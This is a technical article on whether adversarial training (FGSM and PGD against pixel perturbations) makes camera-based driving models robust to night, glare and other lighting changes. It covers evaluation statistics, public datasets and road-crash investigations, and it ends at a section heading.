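# Adversarial training for driving models that must work in different light

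## Driving models, changes of light and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that a search algorithm has altered, within set limits, to make the network's error as large as possible. Researchers developed it to defend image classifiers against people who tamper with images. A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images into detections, a planned path or steering commands. If it learned mostly from daylight, it often fails at night, in glare or in deep shadow. Adversarial training may help, because a network trained on the worst images a search can find might also cope with the less difficult images that changing light produces. How likely this is depends a lot on whether the changes the search can make resemble those that light makes.

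### Driving models

The simplest driving models map an image straight to a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard example, a nine-layer convolutional network built at NVIDIA with about 250,000 adjustable parameters. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. This one takes the picture from a single front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r itself becomes infinite on a straight road. Training minimised the squared difference between this output and the human driver's steering, and nobody labelled road edges or lane markings. The team had about 72 hours of driving by day and night, some of it with low sun glaring off the road, so even this early network wasn't purely a daylight model.

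A modular system divides driving among separate components. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues, 2020) describes a layout in which separate networks find traffic signs, traffic lights and other vehicles, another marks out the drivable road, and later components locate the car, propose paths, choose one and follow it. Engineers can test each part alone, but errors in one part affect those that follow. If the detector misses a pedestrian in shadow, the planner chooses a path without accounting for that person.

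Multi-module end-to-end systems train their separate parts together. UniAD (2023) combines detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (which patches of ground are taken) and planning in one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how the modules pass learned vectors, called queries, to one another, so that training can adjust the earlier modules to reduce error in the final plan. Some newer models also produce a written explanation. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters and outputs its reasons along with 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds.

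Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a jointly trained model may rely on the car's own motion and its route, and underuse the camera. In tests under different light, such a model could seem unaffected by darkness simply because it made little use of the image.

### What a change of light does to an image

A camera pixel collects light for the length of the exposure. The electronics amplify the signal by a factor called the gain, and software then adjusts white balance, colour and tone before storing a number, usually between 0 and 255. When the light drops, the camera can expose for longer or raise the gain, but both have drawbacks.

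The price of gain is noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that catches N of them on average will fluctuate by about √N. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, a physics-based simulation of driving scenes, put the catch in large regions of a night scene at a few dozen photons per pixel in a 16-millisecond exposure. With 36 photons the fluctuation is 6, or 17% of the signal. With 10,000 it is 1%. The electronics add noise of their own when they read the pixel out. *Adaptive Enhancement of Extreme Low-Light Images* (2020) gives a common approximation for the two together, in which a true intensity x produces a recorded value y:

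$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\ \beta_{read} + \beta_{shot}\,x)$$

The first term of the variance is the readout noise and the second is the photon noise, which grows with the signal. More digital gain brightens a dark picture but increases both terms, and it can't recover light that didn't reach the sensor.

A long exposure can clip the bright parts of an image, because each pixel has a maximum signal it can record. It also has a minimum, below which noise swamps the signal. *High Dynamic Range SLAM with Map-Aware Exposure Time Control* (2018) explains that the ratio between these limits is the same at any exposure time, so changing the exposure shifts the range of brightness a pixel can record but does not widen it. By day, an exposure short enough to keep the sky from clipping makes cars in shadow harder to see, as *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) describes. The problem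 is worse at night, when a headlight can be five orders of magnitude brighter than the dark road beside it. Liu and colleagues compared phone photographs with simulated images at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Cyclists in these images became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, until flare from the headlights behind them spread and hid much of their outline. Flare is light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, and it creates contrast in the image that does not exist in the scene.

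Light also changes from place to place within a picture. Shadows draw edges across the road. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), a study of lane detection, simulates these along with reflections of the sun, streetlights and vehicles, which on a wet road can cover the lane markings completely. And at night the light comes from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues model the light from a scene as a weighted sum:

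$$L_{total} = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

with one term each for the sky, headlights, streetlights and other lamps. Going from day to night lowers the sky's weight by several orders of magnitude and leaves the headlights as bright as they were. The colour shifts too, since lamps and sky have different spectra. No single dimmer switch does this.

The usual simple model of a lighting change is nevertheless a dimmer switch:

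$$x' = ax + b$$

Each pixel value x becomes ax + b, clipped to the range 0 to 255. The factor a scales the differences between pixels, and b shifts all of them up or down. Setting b = (1 − a)m changes contrast around the image's mean brightness m. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, pixels of 200 and 50 become 80 and 20. With a = 1.6 and b = 0, pixels of 200 and 170 both become 255, which removes any edge between them.

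The formula covers global brightness, contrast and some clipping. Separate values of a and b for red, green and blue would add a colour cast. The formula leaves out shadows, flare, reflections and new light sources. It also leaves out the change in noise, because multiplying a daytime photograph by 0.4 dims the signal and its noise together and so keeps the daytime signal-to-noise ratio. If the stored values follow a typical gamma curve, the tone adjustment in most image files, a factor of 0.4 corresponds to roughly an eighth of the light, which is typical of a gloomy afternoon rather than night.

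Results with Alpamayo R1 fit this. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips and measured the average distance between its planned waypoints and the path the car took. Scaling the brightness by 0.4 or by 1.6 raised that distance from 2.00 metres to only 2.06, while the heaviest random noise raised it to 2.30. Darkening the images did change the wording of the model's explanation in 39% of clips. Good results on images with scaled brightness also don't show that a model would pass a test at night.

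### Attacks, corruptions and natural shift

Papers use the word "robustness" for at least three problems, and a good result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

One is resistance to deliberate attacks, where somebody picks a small change to the image with a particular model in mind. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, divide these into white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model's internals, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only query the model or practise on a substitute. Another is resistance to corruptions: simulated noise, blur, fog or loss of contrast, not aimed at any model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two as worst case and average case. For a classifier f, an image x with the right label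 y, and a set C of corruptions, the quantities are roughly

$$\text{attacks: } P\big(f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big) \qquad \text{corruptions: } \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

where δ is the attacker's change and ε limits its size. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, and brightness and contrast are among the 15.

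The remaining problem is natural distribution shift, where the model meets real images from conditions unlike those it trained in. Images from a night drive are an example, because they are recorded at night rather than made by altering daytime images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but even that left most of the accuracy gap between standard and shifted test images. The classifiers recognised everyday objects, so the finding is a warning for driving models but doesn't settle whether they behave the same way.

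The three problems overlap somewhat. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, still made a classifier's answers noticeably steadier under common small changes such as shifts in brightness. That is about the best reason to expect adversarial training to help with changes of light. But the changes they tested were mild and simulated, so someone still has to check whether the benefit holds at dusk in the real world.

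### The training objective

Standard training minimises the average error on the training images as they are. For n images $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with parameters θ, and a loss L that measures how wrong an output is, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training a model to minimise its average error over the training images is called empirical risk minimisation. If 95% of those images were taken in daylight, they contribute 95% of the terms in the average, so a large error on the few night images barely changes it.

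Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, written here for a finite training set, it is

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\delta \in S} \ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss on an image. The outer minimization then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the changed image. The label $y_i$ stays fixed, so the method assumes that no change in the perturbation set S alters the right answer. That seems reasonable for steering along a bend, but less so when the image is so dark that a sensible driver would slow down.

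The effect of the training depends on the choice of S. Usually, S lets every pixel change independently by at most ε brightness levels, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. This is pixel-level adversarial training, and ε is the pixel budget, often 8 out of 255. Scaling the brightness by a moves a white pixel by 255·|a − 1| levels, so a budget of 8 allows brightness changes of only about 3% in an image that contains white. The 0.4 scaling above moves a pixel of 200 by 120 levels, fifteen times the budget. This S is also full of fine speckled patterns that no lamp or cloud would produce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) acknowledged in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that ordinary data augmentation adds changes that people expect to meet in use, whereas adversarial training adds inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. Whether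 repairing those flaws also helps the model handle changes of light is an empirical question. Alternatively, one can build S from lighting changes, with limits on a and b instead of on each pixel.

### How the search finds a bad image

Finding the exact worst change is intractable for networks of realistic size, so in practice training relies on approximate searches that follow the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, keeps only the sign and spends the whole budget in one step:

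$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

An imaginary steering model with two input pixels outputs $f = 0.05x_1 - 0.02x_2$ degrees. The pixels are 100 and 60, so the output is 3.8 degrees. The human driver steered 3.0, so the squared error is 0.64. The gradient of this error with respect to the pixels is 2 × 0.8 × (0.05, −0.02) = (0.08, −0.032), with signs (+, −). An adversarial search with a budget of 8 per pixel therefore changes the pixels to 108 and 52. The output becomes 4.36 degrees and the squared error 1.85, nearly three times as large. Brightening both pixels by 8 would have raised the output only to 4.04 degrees, because the two effects partly cancel. The search does more damage because it can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour.

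Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. For example, a small colour image of 160 by 48 pixels contains 23,040 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. If a linear unit takes these as input and its weights all have size 0.01, changing one number by 8/255 moves the output by 0.0003. Changing all of them by the same amount, each in its worst direction, moves it by 7.2. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel and move it by something like 0.05.

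Training on random noise is therefore no substitute for the search. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an undefended network got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Two networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong.

One big step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, which in a deep network it generally doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

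$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi_S$ stands for projection: any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget goes back to the edge of it. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point within the budget. In the two-pixel model, with α = 2 and a random start at (103, 55), the search runs like this:

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Output (degrees) | Squared error |
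|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 60 | 3.80 | 0.64 |
| Random start | 103 | 55 | 4.05 | 1.10 |
| Step 1 | 105 | 53 | 4.19 | 1.42 |
| Step 2 | 107 | 52 (51 before projection) | 4.31 | 1.72 |
| Step 3 | 108 (109 before projection) | 52 (50 before projection) | 4.36 | 1.85 |

PGD reaches the same result as FGSM here because this toy model is linear. In a real network, the two usually give different results. PGD's random start also helps with steering models. If the model outputs exactly the target angle of 3.0 degrees on the original image, the gradient of the squared error is zero there, so FGSM changes nothing.

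PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other searches using only gradients won't do much better. Training holds the network fixed while PGD searches for a high-loss version of each image in the batch, then updates the parameters on those versions and repeats with the next batch. With seven search steps, each update takes about eight times the computation of a standard one.

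### Other uses of the word "adversarial"

The driving literature also uses "adversarial training" for work in which no pixel changes. *ADV-0*, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains a driving policy against other road users whose behaviour a second model controls:

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \ J(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{P}_\psi)$$

J is the reward that the driving policy $\pi_\theta$ collects when the traffic $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ behaves as badly as it plausibly can. The max and min are swapped only because J is a reward and not a loss. Training a policy against aggressive cut-ins does not specifically prepare it for glare. Adversarial training also includes feature training with a domain discriminator, in which one network is trained to tell whether an image came from, say, day or night, and the other is trained to produce image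 features that prevent the first from telling them apart.

### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is performance on unaltered images from the conditions seen in training. Robust accuracy is performance on images altered by an attack of stated strength. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for standard training. With an attack budget of 8, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A stronger search finds more failures, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Most driving models don't sort images into classes, so their clean and robust performance is measured by detection scores, errors in metres or numbers of crashes.

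Whether a test lets the model's mistakes affect its later inputs matters just as much. An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with recorded human driving, without letting the model drive. It is easy to run and repeat, and the Alpamayo figures above come from one. But the recorded path is only one driver's choice among several good ones, and the model's mistakes don't change the next image. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, in simulation or on a road, so its errors affect what the camera records next. Guan and colleagues point out that small deviations can carry a car into positions rare in its training data, where it makes further errors. They also describe non-reactive simulation, a compromise that scores a plan on real recorded scenes while the other traffic moves as recorded.

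In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues ran a simple closed-loop test by warping recorded video to match where their network would have steered. They counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and counted each intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds make 90% autonomy. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) ran a more informative test for changes of light in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. They trained small steering networks on summer and winter drives, then tested each one 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night) in a simulator built from real recordings. They counted the number of times the car left the road. The training data contained no autumn or night images, so the summer and winter runs measure ordinary driving and the autumn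 and night runs measure driving under natural shift, all without an attack.

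## Testing a driving model under different light before changing it

Before a team tries adversarial training, it needs to measure how much worse its current model drives when the light changes, so that it can tell afterwards whether the training helped. The effect of light is hard to isolate because night drives usually differ from day drives in other ways. There is less traffic at night, the route may be different, and the night footage may come from winter and the day footage from summer.

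### Changing only the light

The cleanest test is to drive the car along the same route at different hours, in the same season and in dry weather, with the same camera and software. A second daytime drive shows how much the score varies when the light stays the same. If two daytime drives differ by 4 points, a 5-point drop at dusk is only weak evidence that the model drives worse in that light.

A driving model needs a separate score for each kind of light: overcast day, low sun ahead, deep shade, dusk, lit streets at night, and unlit roads at night. An average over all of them can hide a large change. Suppose 90% of test runs are in daytime, and a model fails in 2% of daytime runs and 20% of night runs, for an average failure rate of 3.8%. A new version fails in 3% of daytime runs and 10% of night runs, for an average of 3.7%. The average barely changes, although the night failure rate has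 halved and the daytime rate has risen by half.

The gap between night and day isn't enough by itself either, because a model that drove equally badly at all hours would have no gap. In this example the gap shrinks from 18 points to 7, but one point of that 11-point drop comes from worse driving by day.

The team should also keep some real lighting conditions out of training. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for light that is absent from its training data, and a night test can't check this if the training data include night drives. One reasonable split is to train on daytime drives, use dusk to choose settings such as the pixel budget, and save night and low sun for the final test. If the team keeps whichever version scores best at night, the night data have influenced the model even though it never trained on them. Each drive must stay within one part of the split, because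 neighbouring video frames are almost identical.

### A closed-loop test of five factors

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran a large test of roughly this kind. They described driving conditions by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). They counted how many of these differed between training and test. Going from a summer day to a summer night counts as one change, and from a spring day to a summer night as two.

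The test was closed-loop and used VISTA, a simulator that warps video of real drives to match the model's steering. The models controlled steering and speed. Each run lasted up to 200 steps at 30 frames per second, and ended early if the car crashed or left the road. Each configuration had 100 runs, and every model in a comparison had the same routes and random seeds.

Changing the light was one of the two most damaging single changes. Going from day to night cut performance by 31.0% on average, about the same as going from country to town (31.2%). Swapping cars for animals cut it by 10.3%, and moderate rain by only 6.9%. Going from night to day cut it by even more, 67.4%, so a model that has learned to drive in one kind of light won't necessarily drive well in the other. The effect of changing seasons varied widely, with drops of 9.6% from summer to autumn, 15.2% from summer to spring and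 84.6% from autumn to spring.

Changing the season and time of day together reduced performance far more than changing the time of day alone. Performance fell by 81.0% from spring days to summer nights and by 68.8% from autumn days to summer nights. It fell by only 28.6% from country roads by day to town at night, slightly less than when either the location or the time of day changed alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may reveal some of the edges that darkness hides.

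Part of the jump from 31% to 81% may reflect a weaker model. The 81% involves a shift from spring to summer, so it must come from a model trained in spring, and the only one that Mallak and Maalouf describe is a plain network trained on five drives. The 31% for night alone probably comes from summer-trained models, some of which used pre-trained features and lost much less.

The choice of network made a big difference. The plain models were trained only on the driving data. They included a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. The other models used pre-trained features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large networks trained on general images (with accompanying text for CLIP and BLIP-2). Mallak and Maalouf left these large networks unchanged and trained a small transformer on their features. All the models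 in the table were trained on drives along rural roads on dry summer days.

| Model | Average success in changed conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 16.8 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 49.2% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 16.8 ms |
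| Recurrent convolutional network, 16 frames | 47.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 17.3 ms |
| DINO features | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The plain convolutional network and the single-frame transformer both scored 100% in their training conditions, so most of their loss came with the first change. A still simpler network, with no convolutions, averaged 36.9% in changed conditions. Pre-trained features prevented most of the loss but made the models slower. On the hardware that Mallak and Maalouf used, the DINO version took slightly longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each frame at 30 frames per second. The BLIP-2 version was so slow that a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 70 metres before the model responded.

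Using 16 frames instead of one made the transformer worse. But the multi-frame models scored only about 60% even in the conditions they had trained in, so they had a problem before the light changed, and the result doesn't show that earlier frames are useless at night. Earlier frames ought to help in the dark, because averaging 16 noisy readings of a still scene cuts the random noise to a quarter.

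Mallak and Maalouf also varied the training data. Increasing the number of summer drives from 5 to 14 raised the transformer's average modestly, from 52.4% to 57.2%. They give the gain from scale as 11.8 points, but that figure compares 5 spring drives with 14 summer ones, so it mixes the amount of data with the season. A model trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for the one trained on five spring drives.

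A transformer trained on five snowy winter drives scored 98.0% after one change in conditions, against 65.5% for its summer counterpart, but the two models almost certainly faced different changes. Of the test conditions that Mallak and Maalouf list for their BLIP-2 models, only one differs from a snowy winter day with cars in a single factor, and it has animals in place of the cars. The summer model's single changes include switching to night or to town. After two changes, the winter and summer models scored about the same, at 49.1% and 50.0%.

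For the BLIP-2 version, adding summer night drives to the summer day drives used for training raised the score in town by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered the score in the original training conditions from 100% to 98.3%. The score on rural nights with animals also fell, from 86.2% to 80.8%, even though the added drives were at night.

### What the 31% leaves open

Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that they tested in simulation and that their categories are coarse. "Night" could mean a lit street or an unlit lane, and the study has no category for dusk, low sun or deep shade. A model might lose 31% at night and nothing at dusk, or do well at both times but fail when the sun is straight ahead.

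The runs are also very short, since 200 steps at 30 frames per second take 6.7 seconds. The BLIP-2 model scored 92.1% on rural summer nights. If that is the share of runs it completed, and failures are equally likely at any moment, the model would complete a full minute less than half the time.

A bigger problem is that more than the light may have changed. The study matched its other factors by category, and the test scenes were never the ones used in training, so a night test also used a different stretch of road. The scores in town suggest that this mattered. The BLIP-2 model trained only on rural summer days scored 60.6% in a dry town by day, 80.7% in town in the rain and 84.8% in town at night. Rain and darkness don't make towns easier to drive in, so the dry daytime recordings probably came from harder streets. The 31% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what happens when a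 model trained on daytime driving is used at night, but some of it may have nothing to do with light. A team can separate the effect of light from that of the road by driving the same route at several times of day.

### How many runs a test needs

One hundred runs per condition is a common choice, and Lechner and colleagues used the same number, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare failures. Say a model completes 100 night runs without a crash. If its true crash rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The highest crash rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

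$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

A model with a perfect score could therefore still crash about once every 34 runs. After n runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to lower the limit to 1% and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. If one model crashes in 5 runs out of 100 and another in 12 out of 100, the difference is not statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would split 17 crashes at least this unevenly about 13% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 95% interval for the difference in crash rates runs from roughly −1 to 15 percentage points. If the true rates were 5% and 12%, a team would need about 250 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

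By this standard, the rise from 60.6% to 70.1% in town is not reliable. If those are success rates over 100 independent runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that wide nearly one time in five.

Matched runs, in which both models start from the same places, can give stronger evidence from the same number of runs. Suppose one model crashes in 12 of 100 places, and the other crashes in only 5 of those 12. The models differ in 7 runs, and all 7 favour the second model. If the models were equally good, all 7 would favour the same model only 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷). If the 17 crashes instead happened in 17 different places, the split would be 12 to 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 14% of the time. The crash totals are the same in both cases, so a team should keep the result of every run and not only the totals. Mallak and Maalouf specify matched tests of this kind.

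They also correct for making many comparisons, which matters when each kind of light has its own score. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. They use the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

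This arithmetic is reliable only if the runs are independent. A hundred runs on the same kilometre of road mostly measure how the model handles that kilometre. Twenty runs on each of five roads would be better, and one run on each of a hundred roads better still.

### Real images taken in poor light

A team without its own night recordings can start with public datasets recorded in real darkness. These allow only open-loop tests of detection, segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian) or planning.

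| Dataset | Light | Labels | Same places by day and night? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Night, plus fog, rain and snow | A class for each pixel | Yes, roughly matched clear images |
| Dark Zurich | Day, twilight and night | A class for each pixel, for a small set of night images only | Yes, matched by GPS |
| BDD100K | Day, dawn or dusk, and night | Boxes around objects, lane markings, drivable road; tags for weather and time of day | No |
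| nuScenes | Mostly day, some night | 3D boxes around objects, from six cameras with lidar and radar; written scene descriptions mention night | No |

ACDC and Dark Zurich come closest to changing only the light, because the place stays roughly fixed. BDD100K is much larger and its tags make it easy to separate dusk from night, but the night clips show different streets from the day clips. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, so a team should check which city its night scenes are in before comparing them with the rest. None of the four has a tag for glare. A team can find glare by working out the sun's position from the time and place of each recording, then picking out images in which a low sun was in front of the camera.

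Night seems to be the hard case in these data. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) tested a segmentation network on each ACDC condition. They had built the network on a large pre-trained model and tuned it on clear images. The overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area and averaged over classes, was 78.6% in clear conditions, 78.7% in rain, 77.0% in snow and 57.8% at night.

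The object detection results on ACDC show why differences in scores between conditions shouldn't be taken too literally. A detector trained on all of ACDC's conditions scored 32.3 on clear images and 53.0 in fog, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Fog doesn't make objects easier to detect, so the foggy images probably contain easier objects. The night images could also contain easier or harder objects.

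Darkening daytime photographs avoids this problem because the scene stays the same. It also takes little work, and a model that fails on darkened images clearly has a problem with brightness. A pass is much weaker evidence, because scaling the brightness leaves the daytime pattern of light in place. A model that finds the road by its border with a bright sky could pass this test and still fail on an unlit road at night, where the sky is black.

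More elaborate synthetic images also seem to fall short of real ones. Shapiro and colleagues used simulation and image-generating networks to turn clear photographs into night scenes and bad weather, then trained detectors on the results. The best of these detectors scored 22.1 at night, barely above the 22.0 from simple adjustments of brightness, colour and blur. Training on real images from the adverse conditions gave 25.6. The real images also added new streets and objects, so light can't account for the whole difference. Still, if synthetic night images are less useful for training, a good test score on them is a poor substitute for a good score on real ones.

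### Failures on the road

Glare and other conditions that impair cameras matter outside the laboratory, as investigations of driver-assistance systems show. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system since October 2024. The system perceives the road only through cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave the driver no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

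That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. Tesla judged that a later update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described gaps in its data, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

The investigation is about glare, fog and airborne dust more than ordinary darkness. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla that July, NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear for itself, and noted that headlights may take care of darkness. It asked for the system's maximum detection distance separately for clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by lighting. Nobody can calculate how much more often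 the cars crash in glare without knowing how far they drove in it.

Evidence about darkness comes from two fatal crashes in early 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction in one case and to alcohol and distraction in the other.

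Darkness may have played only a small part in these two crashes. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to avoid false alarms, so at the speeds of both crashes it wouldn't have responded to a stopped car in daylight either. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) does list poor illumination as a possible limit on BlueCruise, which combines cameras with radar. The separate emergency braking system might have done better in daylight, but neither crash shows whether it would have.

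## Training against small pixel changes

Pixel-level adversarial training is the most common form of the method, but it usually limits each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels, far less than a change of light causes. Halving an image's brightness moves a pixel from 200 to 100, which is 12.5 times the limit. Only nearly black pixels, those at 16 or below, stay within it.

Measuring the change over the whole image leads to the same conclusion. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared clean and corrupted versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they measured the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The mildest brightness corruption moved an image by 2.26 on average and the most severe by 12.95. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072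 numbers, so an adversary that changed each by the full 8 levels would move the image by only 1.74 (√3072 × 8/255).

The training therefore never includes a substantially darkened image. If it helps in the dark, the network must have learned features that also happen to work in dark images.

The two-pixel steering model from earlier shows why training against small pixel changes doesn't automatically prepare a model for different light. It outputs 0.05x₁ − 0.02x₂, which is 3.8 degrees for pixels of 100 and 60, and an adversary that can change each pixel by up to 8 can move that output by 0.56 degrees. Another model, 0.038x₁, also outputs 3.8 degrees, but the same adversary can move it by only 0.30. Adversarial training would favour the second model, but halving the brightness cuts both outputs to 1.9 degrees. Real networks aren't linear and can learn to compensate for brightness, but the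 pixel-level objective doesn't reward them for it.

### Why the training helps with noise

For random noise there is a good argument that small adversarial changes should matter. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier. If it gets a fraction μ of images wrong under random noise of standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

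$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is much further away, at 5.54, but most of that movement is in directions that don't lead towards the error. If training doubled the distance to the nearest error, the formula says that the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million.

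Ford and colleagues checked the formula on real networks and found that most images lay close to its prediction. They also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark described earlier. The network averaged 80.9% accuracy, against 76.3% for standard training. On shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8%.

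The argument doesn't cover dimming or loss of contrast, because these don't move an image in a random direction. On contrast and fog, adversarial training made the network worse:

| Severity | Contrast remaining | Contrast: standard | Contrast: adversarial | Fog: standard | Fog: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 94.2% | 84.6% | 94.8% | 84.7% |
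| 3 | 40% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 92.5% | 76.4% | 91.7% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 15% | 85.66% | 55.29% | 76.6% | 44.2% |

The adversarially trained network was already about 8 points behind on unaltered images, and the gap is the same size at the mildest severity of contrast or fog. At the highest severity, it grows to 30 points for contrast and 32 for fog, so the corruption itself accounts for more than 20 points of each gap.

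Adversarial training lowered accuracy on brightened images from 94.0% to 87.1%, averaged over the five severities. This drop is slightly smaller than the one on clean images. Beyond this general loss of accuracy, adversarial training neither helped nor hurt with brightness. But the brightness corruption in this benchmark only makes images lighter, so the result is a better guide to overexposure than to dusk.

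### The frequency account

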